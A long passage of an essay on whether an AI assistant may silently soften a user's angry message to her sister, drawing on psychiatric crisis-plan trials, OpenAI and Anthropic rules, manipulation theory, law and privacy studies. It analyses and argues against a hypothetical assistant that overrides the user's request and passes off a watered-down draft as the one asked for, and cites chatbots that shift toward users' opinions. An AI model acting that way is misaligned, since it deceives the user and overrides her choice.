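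In France, the same psychiatrists mostly treated patients both in and out of hospital. Only six of the 40 worked solely with outpatients, according to *Psychiatric advance directives facilitated by peer workers among people with mental illness*. A psychiatrist who had read a patient's directive in the clinic was therefore more likely to be available when the patient needed admission.

The French trial also had more room to show a benefit. Its participants were at much higher risk, since people in its control group were twice as likely to have a compulsory admission as those in the English control group, and over a shorter period. Only 7% of the French control group wrote a directive, whereas everyone in the English control group was supposed to have a care plan that covered what to do in a crisis.

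Chance could also explain some of the disagreement. CRIMSON's estimated odds ratio was 0.90 (values below 1 favour the plans), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.58 to 1.39. The French estimate was 0.58, at the lower limit of that interval. CRIMSON is therefore weak evidence that joint crisis plans do nothing, although it does show that a hospital system can make them without much commitment and see little benefit.

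### What happened to the French directives

Only 29 people in the French intervention group used their directive in a crisis during the year, and their carers followed it in 22 of those cases. At the control group's rate, about 78 people in the intervention group would have had a compulsory admission, but only 53 did. Even if each directive that carers followed had prevented one compulsory admission, that would explain only 22 of the difference of about 25.

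Most of those 22 directives surely didn't prevent an admission on their own, so something else probably helped, perhaps the peer workers or the experience of thinking through the last crisis. Tinland and colleagues suggest that people with directives may have become more willing to go into hospital voluntarily. Their figures fit this. Of those who went into hospital, all 79 in the control group had at least one compulsory admission, whereas 17 of the 70 in the directive group had only voluntary ones.

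As with the animation in the virtual casino, the preparation may have helped people who did not see their earlier decision again at the critical moment.

### From a clinic to a chat log

These plans differ from most of what an assistant remembers because the patient writes them for later use, knowing who will read them and roughly when. A passing remark about her sister has no such purpose, so the fact that safety plans work doesn't justify quoting the remark back to her in a quarrel. Sunday's rule is closer to a plan because she meant it for a future evening, but she wrote it in one go and nobody asked her what it should cover.

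An assistant could ask her whether "anything" includes an apology, whether it should refuse to write a draft or only remind her, and what it should do if she says on Thursday that she has changed her mind. Her answers would turn a loose instruction into a standing agreement. The assistant could check a few months later whether she still wants it, as CRIMSON's facilitators did after nine months. The agreement should stay in her own words, since people were less committed to goals that an AI had written for them.

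The trained helper is harder to replace. Clinicians can notice when a patient is agreeing just to end the meeting, and peer workers have lived through something similar to what the patient has. Tinland and colleagues note that trials had weaker results when researchers or patient advocates helped with the plans than when clinicians did, so we can't assume a different kind of helper would bring the same benefit. None of these trials used a chatbot as the helper.

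It also matters who holds the plan. CRIMSON's facilitators sent copies to the psychiatrist, the care coordinator and anyone else the patient named. The rule from Sunday is stored in one company's app and isn't visible in any other. She might be better protected if she told a friend about the rule, or asked the friend to read any message to her sister before she sends it.

The evidence applies best to situations like the ones studied. If someone has written a safety plan with a clinician and shared it with an assistant, the assistant has good reason to show it to her when she says she feels suicidal, and to help her reach the people listed on it. The evidence applies less well to an angry text, because the research concerned severe illness and suicide attempts, while the text comes from an ordinary quarrel and she might still be glad she sent it.

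## Honesty about unannounced changes and the effect of explaining them

A patient with a safety plan knows that the plan exists and who will read it. A user doesn't know that anything has changed when an assistant quietly softens her message to her sister on Thursday. She and her sister may both be better off, but the assistant has caused her to believe something false about the draft.

A change can be honest even if the assistant doesn't announce it or the user finds it annoying. Whether it is honest depends on what the assistant does with its guess that the user is angry.

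### Tone, partial refusal and the weakened draft

The assistant could change only how it talks to her, dropping the exclamation marks and the cheerful offer to add an emoji but still writing the cutting message she asked for. Every reply has some tone, and nobody expects a note explaining the choice. The assistant also wouldn't need to explain the draft's tone if she had left it open. If she had asked only for "a message to my sister about the money", a mild draft would have been a fair reading of the request.

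The assistant could also openly refuse part of the job: "I've written about the money and the way she spoke to you. I left out the line about her divorce." The user may find this prissy, but she knows what is missing and can easily add it herself.

Or the assistant could give her the softened draft and say, "Here's your message." That is literally true, but because she asked for a cutting message, it implies that the draft is one, or at least the best the assistant can manage.

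We can tell these cases apart by imagining that the assistant tells her in one sentence what it is doing, and asking what she would do next. Hearing "I'm answering you calmly" would change nothing, but if the assistant said "I took out the insults", she would probably reply "put them back". In that case the softening works only because she doesn't know about it, so the assistant should ask her first.

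A deliberate delay fails this test too, though it's a milder offence. Suppose the assistant holds the draft back for a minute while the screen suggests that it is still writing. She would probably stop waiting if she knew the delay was deliberate.

A weakness of the test is that she might react badly to "I'm answering you calmly because you sound angry" even though only the tone has changed. But she would then be objecting to the guess about her mood, since she still got the message she wanted.

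The assistant can also ask "Do you want this blunt, or milder?" before changing anything, which gives her the choice without telling her that it thinks she's furious. If it does change something, it needs to tell her so to avoid deceiving her, but it doesn't need to tell her why.

### OpenAI's published rules

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version on October 29, 2026. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a feed that tracks the company's announcements, lists no later revision up to November 24.

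The new version of the Model Spec discusses a case very close to the message to the sister. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* reproduces the passage. OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because the model would be substituting its own judgment for the person's. In OpenAI's example, "on reflection a user might regret sending an angry email". The model may raise that possibility and help her think about it, but it may not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as a decision she has already made.

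The softened draft breaks that last rule because the assistant predicts that she will regret the cutting version and acts as if she had already agreed. The reminder follows the rule. A plain "You might regret this in the morning" would too, since OpenAI doesn't require the model to use the person's own earlier words.

OpenAI's definition of honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A model that passes off a weakened draft as the requested one isn't being truthful about what it did.

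OpenAI lets its models use what they remember without mentioning it. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who wants a marketing plan for a restaurant group. ChatGPT should fill in the names of the three restaurants from earlier conversations without asking which company she means. She would have typed the names herself, so this saves her some work without hiding anything she would care about.

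The rules are stricter when a remembered fact affects the answer. If someone comparing job offers said earlier that she wants predictable hours, the model can use that only if it shows the assumption and lets her correct it, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports. And if a user has called herself a committed Democrat, the model mustn't slant its account of a Supreme Court decision to suit her without telling her. She can ask for a partisan account, but the model shouldn't infer that she wants one from what it thinks she would like to hear.

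Clubic also reports the standard behind the political example, which is that users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalization. A user given a softened draft has good reason to wonder whether the unpersonalized one would have been better.

In two of OpenAI's other examples, ChatGPT keeps private information from the people who will read a message, but the user who asked for the message knows what is being left out. Asked to write to colleagues about changing a restaurant, it should mention dietary restrictions but not the pregnancy that the user told it about in another chat. Asked to invite people to a birthday for Leo, who has recently stopped drinking, it should suggest ramen and mini-golf without mentioning his sobriety. On Thursday, by contrast, the assistant would be concealing something about the message from the user herself.

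OpenAI also covers a request much like Sunday's. A user has told ChatGPT to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate lava cake. ChatGPT should ask a simple question and place the order if she confirms. If she wants cupcakes for her child's class, it shouldn't ask, because that isn't the kind of order she was worried about. This is essentially the reminder design with a sensible limit on when to use it.

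Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach the model little about difficult cases. The angry email is open to that criticism, since almost anyone would agree that a model should raise the possible regret instead of secretly rewriting the email. The example doesn't help with the harder case of someone in such a bad state that hearing "you may regret this" would make things worse.

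OpenAI concedes that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version of its guidelines, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. When OpenAI tested its models against an earlier version, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance. These scores are averages over the whole document, so they don't show how often a model weakens an answer without telling the user, but they are low enough to allow for many such cases.

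OpenAI's products haven't always matched its wording. The *Model Spec* of October 27, 2025 promised that users could "always access a transparent experience" through the company's consumer products. By then, the safety router had been sending some of their messages to other models for about a month, and ChatGPT told users which model it was using only if they asked.

### Anthropic's rules for Claude

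Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, deals with watered-down answers more directly. Anthropic wants Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", meaning that Claude may choose what to emphasise and put things kindly, but may not mislead. If Claude declines all or part of a task, it should say so, though it doesn't always have to give its reasons. It should not hand over a "lower-quality or watered-down result while pretending to do otherwise", which Anthropic classes as dishonesty. Claude also shouldn't do something other than what the person asked for unless they want it to.

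These rules apply to nearly every part of the sister example. They allow a calm tone, and they allow the assistant to say "I left out the line about her divorce", with or without a reason. They rule out the softened draft both because it's a different message from the one the user requested and because the assistant pretends it's the same.

OpenAI also moved towards partial help in September 2025, when it switched its models to a refusal style called "safe completion", in which the model gives whatever help it safely can. OpenAI said this should make replies near its safety limits more transparent. That will happen only if the model says what it left out, because a model that is good at answering part of a request can also easily omit the rest without the user noticing.

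Anthropic adds a general warning sign, that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing her. This is useful, but a developer could pass it too easily. A developer who explained on a help page that the assistant sometimes softens messages from angry users could feel quite comfortable about the practice. But a user still wouldn't know when it had happened to her, and if she remembered the page, she would have to suspect every draft she had received. The assistant needs to tell her about the change when it gives her the draft.

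### Hidden influence as manipulation

The softened draft may have a problem besides deception. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argue in *Online Manipulation* (2019) that manipulation is a hidden influence on someone's decisions that exploits weak points in how she makes them.

They contrast it with persuasion and coercion. If the assistant tells the user "Your sister will probably show this to your mother", it is trying to persuade her, and she can weigh the point and send the message anyway. If it refuses to send anything before morning, it takes away an option, which is a form of coercion, but she knows the option is gone and can be angry about that. With the softened draft, the decision feels entirely her own, although the assistant shaped the choice beforehand.

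Susser and his colleagues object to this because they think autonomy requires a person to act on reasons she can recognise and endorse. She can't examine an influence she doesn't know about, so she can't accept or resist it. If it changes what she does, her action partly reflects somebody else's purposes, though she believes it is her own. The objection holds even if the sisters make up over the weekend, because the assistant has still steered the user without her knowledge.

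People don't notice most of what influences them, including the music in a shop and the order of items on a menu. If every unnoticed influence counted as manipulation, the word would be useless, which is why exploiting a weak point matters to the definition. It isn't obvious that the softened draft does this. The assistant doesn't play on the user's anger, as it would if it tried to sell her something while she was furious. I think the weak point is her trust. She assumes that the assistant has tried to do what she asked, and at 11:40 pm she is unlikely to check.

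That seems to be enough, though it makes the case look more like ordinary deception than the targeted advertising that Susser and his colleagues mostly worry about.

A more serious objection is that the softened draft serves her own wish, since she said on Sunday that she regrets what she writes when furious. But she asked for somebody to stop her, which didn't give the assistant permission to fool her. It would be different if she had said, "When I'm furious, tone down what I write to my sister, and don't mention it." The assistant would then be following a standing agreement in which she had knowingly chosen the concealment, much as people ask a friend to hide the chocolate.

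OpenAI's rules appear to leave room for such a request. OpenAI places its principles on the use of context at what it calls user level, and thezvi notes that a user can explicitly override principles at that level. Even with this agreement, the assistant would need to answer truthfully if she asked on Thursday, "Is this really the harshest you can do?" She agreed to softened drafts, and only a much more unusual agreement would cover lying in answer to a direct question.

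### Whether tact excuses it

People who find this too strict can point to how friends behave. A good friend who notices that you are upset speaks more gently and saves bad news for tomorrow, without announcing either change. It would be grating to hear a friend say "I am now being gentle because you seem angry." If we value unannounced tact in people, it seems odd to forbid it in software.

The objection is right about tone, and probably about timing. An assistant that announced every change in its manner would be tiresome, and neither developer asks for that.

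It doesn't cover the draft. If the user rang a friend who writes well and said, "Help me write something that will really sting," a tactful friend might suggest waiting until tomorrow, or help while showing his distaste. If he deliberately wrote something weak and told her it was the best he could do, most people would say he had lied to her. Some would forgive the lie because he meant well and it was late.

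A better example for the other side is the friend who hides a drunk person's car keys and says he hasn't seen them. He silently withholds help and also lies, yet nearly everybody approves because somebody could die, not because he is being tactful. The same reasoning might excuse some concealment when a user is suicidal, but not over an unkind text to a sister.

The friend with the keys will also usually admit at breakfast what he did. He has known her for years, so he has good grounds for guessing that she is drunk, and she can be cross with him if he was wrong. The assistant in the example never tells the user that it softened her draft. A developer who wanted the assistant to act more like a friend could at least have it say on Friday morning, "I toned down last night's message. Here's the version you asked for." That would be better than never telling her, though she may already have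 sent the milder version by then.

A recent experiment suggests why users' comfort is a poor guide here. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026), 224 people discussed self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. Two of the chatbots gradually shifted their position towards the participant's opinion, while the other two stayed balanced. In each pair, one chatbot was full of compliments and the other was neutral.

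When the chatbots shifted towards people's opinions, people found the complimentary one less authentic and trusted it less, but found the neutral one more authentic and trusted it more. Shifting also produced less reactance than keeping a balanced view.

The flattery presumably made the first chatbot's behaviour look like a tactic, and without it the same behaviour seemed sincere. Sun and Wang worry that this gives developers a way to make people trust a chatbot more than it deserves, and they recommend showing users when a chatbot has adapted to them. The experiment was about opinions on cars, and nobody was angry or denied help, so it doesn't show how the user would feel about a softened draft. But it's a warning for any developer who tests silent adjustment by asking people how much they trust the assistant, since that trust could be high because the adjustment is well hidden.

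### What explanations did in Time2Stop

Even if the assistant should be open about its changes, a developer may fear that openness spoils the effect, because a user who reads "I've made this gentler because you sound angry" will just demand the other version. Little research addresses this directly. The closest field experiment tested a phone app that interrupts people when it estimates that they are using their phone too much.

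In *Time2Stop*, Orzikulova, Yan and colleagues (2024) recruited young adults who scored high on a smartphone addiction scale and asked them to choose the apps they wanted help with. The software collected data on their phone use, location, movement and surroundings. Whenever they opened one of those apps, and every five minutes while they used it, a model estimated whether they were overusing it. If so, a pop-up covered the screen, and they could either leave the app or type 12 random digits to carry on. They could also agree or disagree with a statement in the pop-up that they shouldn't be using the app now.

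The study lasted eight weeks. Participants spent two weeks labelling their own phone use to train the model, took a week's break, and then had a week without pop-ups as a baseline. For the last four weeks they got one of four versions each day, in a varying order:

- pop-ups at random moments
- pop-ups timed by a model that never changed
- pop-ups timed by a model that learned from their answers every night
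- the same learning model, with an explanation added

The explanation showed up to three icons for the kinds of data that had counted most, such as "location" or "app usage". Tapping a button gave a little more detail, such as "time at frequent locations". Seventy-one people, aged 18 to 27, provided enough data to analyse.

What Orzikulova and colleagues call accuracy, the share of pop-ups that people marked as correct, was 53.8% higher in relative terms with explanations than with the same learning model unexplained. What they call receptivity, the share of pop-ups after which people left the app or locked the phone, was 11.4% higher. Orzikulova and colleagues present both as benefits of explaining, but the gain in receptivity was only marginally significant (p = 0.07).

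Meanwhile, people didn't use the apps any less on the days with explanations:

| | Learning model, no explanation | Learning model, with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to the chosen apps, compared with the baseline week | 89.8% | 91.7% |
| Time spent in them, compared with the baseline week | 89.9% | 91.7% |
| Participants who ranked this version first of four | 43% | 45% |
| Participants who ranked it third | 8% | 19% |

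The difference in visits was not significant, and neither were the differences in time. People had opened the apps about 95 times a day in the baseline week, so the gap comes to roughly two visits. Even the random pop-ups brought visits down to 93.0%, so nothing about the clever versions made a dramatic difference. (The abstract puts the reduction in visits at 7.0% to 8.9%, which doesn't match the percentages in the results.)

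On average, explaining the pop-ups did not detectably change their effect. People rated the explained version slightly higher for trust and effectiveness, but were also more divided about it. One said the explanations prompted some self-reflection that often ended in putting the phone down. Another said, "I was aware of my phone overuse, so I didn't need explanations." Others found icons like "location" too vague.

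### Agreeing with a guess because it comes with a reason

The rise in accuracy is surprising because the version with explanations used the same model as the version without them, so its timing should have been no better. People were judging the same sort of guess, but they agreed with it more often when it came with a reason.

The explanations may have helped people notice real overuse that they would otherwise have denied, but they may also have led people to agree with bad guesses. The experiment can't separate these effects, because users' own answers were the only measure of whether a pop-up was right. The starting model was also far from reliable. Its F1 score, which combines the share of overuse it caught with the share of its alerts that were right, was about 67%. Orzikulova and colleagues suspect that the explanations "pushed" some participants to act without thinking much, which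 would explain why they left an app more readily and then came back to it.

This is a reason to be careful about giving Thursday's user explanations based on her inferred state. Telling her "It's late and you've used capitals, so you sound angry" might persuade her that she's in no condition to write, even if she has spent four days thinking calmly about what to say. The explanation could also be false. Orzikulova and colleagues warn that the reasons their software displayed may not have been the real ones, and language models aren't especially good at reporting why they produced a particular reply.

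More detailed explanations can expose sensitive facts about a person's behaviour. The researchers also cite earlier work on a stress-management app, which found that most users preferred detailed explanations, although these could make them trust the system less.

Quoting what she said on Sunday avoids most of this. The quotation is short and specific, and she knows better than anyone whether she said it and what she meant. If the assistant says "On Sunday you told me not to let you send anything the same night", it gives its reason for interrupting, and she can check that reason without trusting the assistant's theory of her mood.

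These results don't show what secrecy would have achieved, because the pop-up covered the screen in every version and participants always knew when the app was interfering. Testing concealment would have required another version that, for example, made the chosen apps load slowly without telling participants. Time2Stop also switched versions daily, so a good explanation one day might have affected behaviour the next, which would shrink any measured difference. The participants had also volunteered for help with their phone use, whereas someone using an AI assistant in the middle of a quarrel may not have volunteered for any intervention.

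### Nudges that people know about

Research on defaults comes closer to comparing openness with concealment. A default is the option people get if they don't choose another, and it often influences them without their noticing.

In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), George Loewenstein, Cindy Bryce, David Hagmann and Sachin Rajpal tested the effect of telling people about a default. People filled in a hypothetical advance directive about medical care near the end of life, on a form with one type of care already selected. Some learned about the default before they chose, and others afterwards, with a chance to change their choices. The default still influenced both groups after they learned about it.

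Hendrik Bruns and colleagues found much the same in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018). In their laboratory experiment, a default amount increased people's contributions towards reducing carbon emissions. The researchers told some participants that the default might influence them, others what it was for, and a third group both. None of these disclosures significantly changed the default's effect, and the researchers found no sign that reactance reduced it.

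These results undercut the claim that influence has to be secret to work, but I doubt they extend to the softened draft. Many people have no firm view about a donation of a few euros or a hypothetical medical form, so they are content to keep the default even when they know how it influences them. The user on Thursday has just stated a firm view, so if the assistant tells her it removed the insults, she will most likely ask for them back.

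A default the assistant tells her about might still influence her if it came with a real choice. The assistant could write both versions and put the milder one first, with a note such as "The blunt one is underneath." Some angry people would probably choose the first, if only because they were tired. This would be a nudge in the ordinary sense. It would not deceive her, and she would still be free to send the cutting message.

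### What the law requires

European law forbids some hidden influence, but probably not unannounced changes to an AI assistant's help. Since February 2, 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if a system appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

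The softened draft arguably meets the first two conditions. She sends a mild message because she doesn't know a sharper one was available. But it is hard to see significant harm in an overly polite message. Silent adjustment might fall under the ban if it had worse consequences, for example if an assistant secretly weakened a letter that somebody needed in order to leave a violent partner.

Article 50 of the Act, which applies from August 2, 2026, also requires an organisation that uses an emotion recognition system to tell people when they are exposed to it. The Act defines such a system as one that infers emotions or intentions from *biometric* data, meaning data from a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as her face or voice. The rule therefore may not apply to an assistant that guesses at anger only from the words a user types.

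Typed words aren't biometric data in that sense. In its February 2025 guidelines on the Act's prohibitions, the European Commission says that the definition covers inferring emotion from the way somebody types, but not from the content of a text. An assistant that judges the user's mood from "I want this to really sting" therefore doesn't seem to have to tell her that it did so. It would have to if it made the same judgment from how hard and fast she typed, or from her voice if she dictated the request. This distinction makes some sense as a limit on biometric surveillance, but it does little for a user who wants to know why her message came out soft.

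China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on July 15, 2026. They cover services that imitate a human personality and engage with users emotionally, so they concern AI companions more than an assistant that drafts texts. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China issued for comment in December 2025 would have required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and to step in when they found extreme emotions or signs of addiction. Providers would also have had to remind users that they were talking to an AI and prompt them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. A duty like that would require companies to guess at their users' moods, whereas the European notice applies only to companies that have chosen to do so.

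## Which design feels more like being watched

When the user reads her own words on Thursday night, she learns that the assistant has kept them since Sunday. She may find that creepy, even though she asked it to hold her to the rule. The softened draft doesn't unsettle her in this way, because she doesn't know the assistant has been judging her mood. If she finds out later, she may wonder how long it has been doing this and which of her other messages it changed.

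Reminding users of what they said earlier is the more honest design, but it may feel more intrusive at the time. Users may seem comfortable with silent adjustment only because they don't know about it.

### Collection, awareness and discomfort

Privacy studies often merge what a system collects, what the user knows about it, and how uncomfortable she feels, though any of these can change without the others. To remind her of what she said on Sunday, the company has to store it. A system that guesses her mood from Thursday's message alone could store less about her. But if it saves each guess, the company has a list of the nights when the system classified her as angry or drunk. If she knew about that list, she might mind it much more than a stored sentence she typed herself.

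Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, came close to separating data collection from people's awareness of it. They had 127 people in the US talk to a largely scripted chatbot on two days. It introduced itself to 63 of them as a "friendly stranger" that wouldn't remember the conversation. It introduced itself to the other 64 as a companion that would remember and get to know them, and on the second day it showed them the previous day's chat. In varying order, one conversation covered loneliness and broken relationships, and the other covered topics such as books, music and cooking.

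These are the average ratings, out of 7, for the conversation about loneliness:

| | "Stranger" that forgets | "Companion" that remembers |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort, when loneliness came first | 5.92 | 5.20 |
| Comfort, when loneliness came second | 6.04 | 5.87 |
| Enjoyment, when loneliness came first | 5.09 | 4.88 |
| Enjoyment, when loneliness came second | 4.77 | 5.70 |

Only the differences in the first and last rows were statistically significant. People were less comfortable discussing loneliness with a companion they had just met, but they enjoyed the companion more if they had talked about books first.

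The researchers logged every message in both versions to fix technical problems and count words, but they didn't read them. They collected the same information from everyone, and only people's beliefs about it differed. On the first day, the companion had nothing to remember yet, so the promise to remember was enough to make people less comfortable.

Some of that effect may have had nothing to do with memory, because the stranger also said that forgetting would help it avoid judging people. The conversations were also short, averaging about four minutes. Still, the effect of the order is a useful hint for the reminder design. The user will probably take a sentence about her temper worse if it is the first thing the assistant shows her from its memory than if the assistant has already remembered something harmless, such as her sister's name.

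### What users say about chatbot memory

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27 and mostly students, about ChatGPT's memory. Many misunderstood how it worked. Some thought a chatbot remembered things only within a single conversation, while others thought it trained on their chats. One participant who did AI research had never used the memory feature.

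A reminder would unpleasantly surprise someone who thinks the assistant forgets everything when she closes the window, because she would learn that it doesn't. Without the reminder, she might go on telling it things she doesn't want it to keep.

The interviewees disliked having so little say in what the system stored. Some wanted to approve each memory before the system saved it, and one wanted to write the memories himself or herself instead of having the AI summarize them. They also complained about mistakes. One had asked about combustion, and the topic later turned up in unrelated coursework. Another concern was deletion, as one participant doubted that deleting a memory in the app removed it from the company's database.

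They also wanted to know why the system had used a memory. One complained that ChatGPT announced when it had updated a memory but "won't tell you which memory was used", and wondered whether it used all of them every time. OpenAI has since partly addressed this with the list of sources that can appear under a personalized reply. A reminder that quotes Sunday's rule shows the user which memory was used. If the assistant instead softened a draft because of that rule without saying so, the user would have the same problem as these interviewees.

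People also disagree about whether an assistant should keep painful conversations. *Customizing Emotional Support* (Zheng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) studied 22 people with moderate to high loneliness who built their own support chatbots, used them for seven to ten days, and then gave interviews and sketched improvements. Six wanted to remove conversations with negative content. One explained that after venting, "I wouldn't want similar topics to be brought up in our next interaction." Another six wanted the chatbot to keep everything, and one argued that real relationships include hard times too. Another participant suggested blocking certain memories for a while and reactivating them later.

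No single default would suit all of these people. The user's rule about her sister came out of quarrels she may not want to revisit, and if she deletes a painful conversation, she might accidentally delete the rule too. An assistant could offer to forget the quarrel and keep the rule. Some AI companions have brought up old grievances at a bad moment, and forgetting the quarrel would also make that less likely.

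Both groups were small and Chinese, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that people in Western countries may be more cautious about privacy. Interviews like these are good for finding out what people object to, but they can't show how common each objection is.

### A robot that remembered people's favourite food

One experiment found no sign that being remembered made people uneasy. In *Not Forgotten*, Aschenbrenner, Heisler and colleagues (2026) asked people at a German university, mostly students, for their names and five preferences, such as their comfort food, hobby and dream destination. A week later, 43 of them watched two videos of a humanoid robot head called Kim answering the same six prompts. In one, Kim gave generic answers, such as suggesting pizza. In the other, it used what the viewer had written: "How about ordering some Ramen? You mentioned it's your go-to comfort meal."

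Viewers rated how creepy, scary, uncanny and weird the robot seemed. The average was almost the same without memory (4.22 out of 7) as with it (4.23), with a Cohen's d of 0.00. Viewers also rated the robot with memory as more trustworthy, at 4.09 compared with 3.21. These results are decent evidence that recalling personal information doesn't always seem creepy.

But it was an easy test. The memories were pleasant, and being reminded that you like ramen is very different from being reminded that you write things you regret when you're furious with your sister. People also watched only one video of the robot using the memories, instead of talking to it. They had filled in the questionnaire just a week earlier, so they had little reason to wonder where the robot had got the information. Aschenbrenner and colleagues acknowledge that people might react differently if a robot unexpectedly recalled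 something sensitive in a live conversation.

The questions also may not have measured discomfort about being watched, since none of the four words was about privacy or surveillance. People rated even the forgetful robot slightly above the middle of the scale, presumably because a talking robot head is unsettling whatever it remembers. The null result therefore doesn't contradict the flossing study, in which a text chatbot that quoted people's earlier words raised some privacy concerns.

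### Open and covert data use in advertising

None of these studies covers what happens when people discover that a system has been using information about them without saying so. Advertising researchers have studied this because personalised ads can attract customers but can also reveal that a company has been tracking them.

Aguirre, Mahr and colleagues (2015), in *Unraveling the personalization paradox*, compared overt data collection, which the company tells people about, with covert collection, which they don't know about. A field study on Facebook and data from an advertising campaign showed sharp drops in clicks when customers realised that a company had collected their information without consent. In three experiments, people said they were more likely to click on highly personalised ads if the company had collected the information openly rather than covertly. The researchers put the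 difference down to a feeling of vulnerability, which they describe as a sense of lost control.

They also give a real example, in which the clothing retailer Urban Outfitters launched a website that changed according to each customer's gender. Customers noticed and accused it of being "too close for comfort", and the company soon dropped the idea.

Silent adjustment resembles covert data collection, except that a shopper can see that an ad uses information about her. The advertising results therefore suggest how a user might react if she discovered the adjustment, but not how she'd feel while unaware of it. Some ChatGPT subscribers were furious when they discovered the safety router, though many also had other complaints.

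A reminder can also rely on covert collection, even when it quotes the user's own words. The user knew on Sunday that she was giving the assistant a rule to use later. But if it had saved her passing remark about fighting with her sister at the holidays without telling her, and quoted that on Thursday, she would be in much the same position as the shopper. It would help if the assistant replied on Sunday, "I'll save that and remind you."

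However, being open about the data doesn't always make people feel better. Kim, Barasz and John (2019), in *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?*, studied what happens when a company explains how it used people's information to target an ad. The explanation backfired when it revealed a practice that people considered unacceptable. People were less accepting when the company had inferred the information than when they had stated it themselves, and less accepting when it came from outside the website showing the ad.

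The Intercept (2018) suggested that this was probably why Facebook told its users so little about how it targeted them. A company that guesses at its users' moods may be similarly tempted to keep guessing in secret if telling people "we thought you were drunk" would drive them away.

These results may not apply directly to the assistant. Clicks and intentions to click don't measure feeling watched, since people may ignore an ad because it is irritating or irrelevant. An advertiser also uses personal information to sell something, whereas the assistant would be using Sunday's rule because she asked it to, which should make the reminder more welcome than a targeted ad. The softened draft could be less welcome than an ad, because she relies on the assistant in a way that nobody relies on an ad.

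Aguirre and colleagues found that showing ads on a trusted website, or adding an icon that explained the data collection, could offset the negative reaction to covert collection. The icon at least gives people information. But if people are comfortable only because they trust the website, their comfort is little evidence that the company deserves that trust.

### Her words or the system's guess

The results on targeted ads suggest that people mind less when a system uses what they told it than when it uses what it inferred about them. The students interviewed about ChatGPT's memory felt much the same. One compared having it infer things about them to "running naked". Others wanted to know what it had inferred, how confident it was, and how to delete those inferences. Students could withhold a fact by not typing it, but they had no obvious way to stop the system from guessing.

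However, some people want an assistant to guess how they feel. In the study of emotional-support chatbots, seven of the 22 participants hoped for a chatbot sensitive to their emotional or physical state. One participant had been annoyed when a chatbot responded to complaints with jokes instead of comfort, and designed an "emotion recognition" button that would make the AI pay more attention to the feelings in a message. Three others designed screens where they could enter their mood at the start of a conversation.

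These people were asking for comfort, while the user on Thursday is asking for a cutting message. They might welcome an assistant that noticed their distress but still object if it used the same guess to withhold something. Several also wanted control over the guess or a way to report their mood themselves. Selecting a mood from a menu is another way of telling the assistant something, so their designs fit the idea that it matters who supplied the information.

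The distinction is less clear when an assistant paraphrases. "You tend to lash out at your sister" is based on what the user said, but it is the assistant's conclusion about her, and she may resent it as much as she would a guess. Quoting her exactly avoids this. The assistant also needs a good answer if she asks why it brought up the rule tonight. "Because you sounded furious" would show that it was assessing her mood, but "Because you asked for a message to your sister at 11:40 pm" would not.

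How often the assistant asks probably matters as well. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 450 people in the US used an AI agent that wrote messages for them in a simulated group chat with colleagues or relatives. Some had to approve every message, some could only watch, and some had to approve only the messages in which a detector found potentially sensitive information. People who approved only the flagged messages felt more in control than those who approved everything. They also trusted the agent more, worried less about privacy, and were better at spotting private information in its messages.

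The worry in that experiment was that the agent would reveal something to other people, which is different from feeling watched by the agent itself. Still, the experiment gives some reason to doubt that asking permission for every remembered detail would reassure anyone. An assistant that shows the user a memory only when it bears on a decision may leave her feeling more in control.

### When memory gets people to say more

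People who feel comfortable with an assistant may also tell it more. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 chatbot users in the US who had experienced a chatbot as empathic. Most didn't believe that it cared about them, but its detailed understanding of their situation led them to share more sensitive information than they otherwise would have.

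*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, October 2026) looked at whether memory itself has this effect. In the main experiment, a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, played 300 users whose ages, jobs, incomes and other characteristics came from US census records. Each user had 80 conversations with an assistant that could consult its memory and 80 with one that couldn't. Both versions saved a summary after every conversation, and the assistant's model then tried to work out 24 facts about the user from those summaries.

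Averaged over four models, it got about 59% of the facts right when the assistant had used memory and 53% when it hadn't. The simulated users disclosed about as much in their opening messages either way. The difference appeared after the assistant replied, when they gave away one of the facts outright in 18.5% of their messages if the assistant had used memory and 12.1% if it hadn't.

This happened because the assistant often wrote as if something it remembered or had guessed were true, and the user confirmed it or didn't correct it. In one example, a user mentions changing shifts, the assistant later assumes the user does shift work, and the user agrees and adds a detail, which then appears in the next summary. Withholding facts didn't necessarily protect the simulated users either. In a version where they tried not to state any of the facts, the model's guesses shifted towards sensitive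 answers after a refusal, such as having no health insurance.

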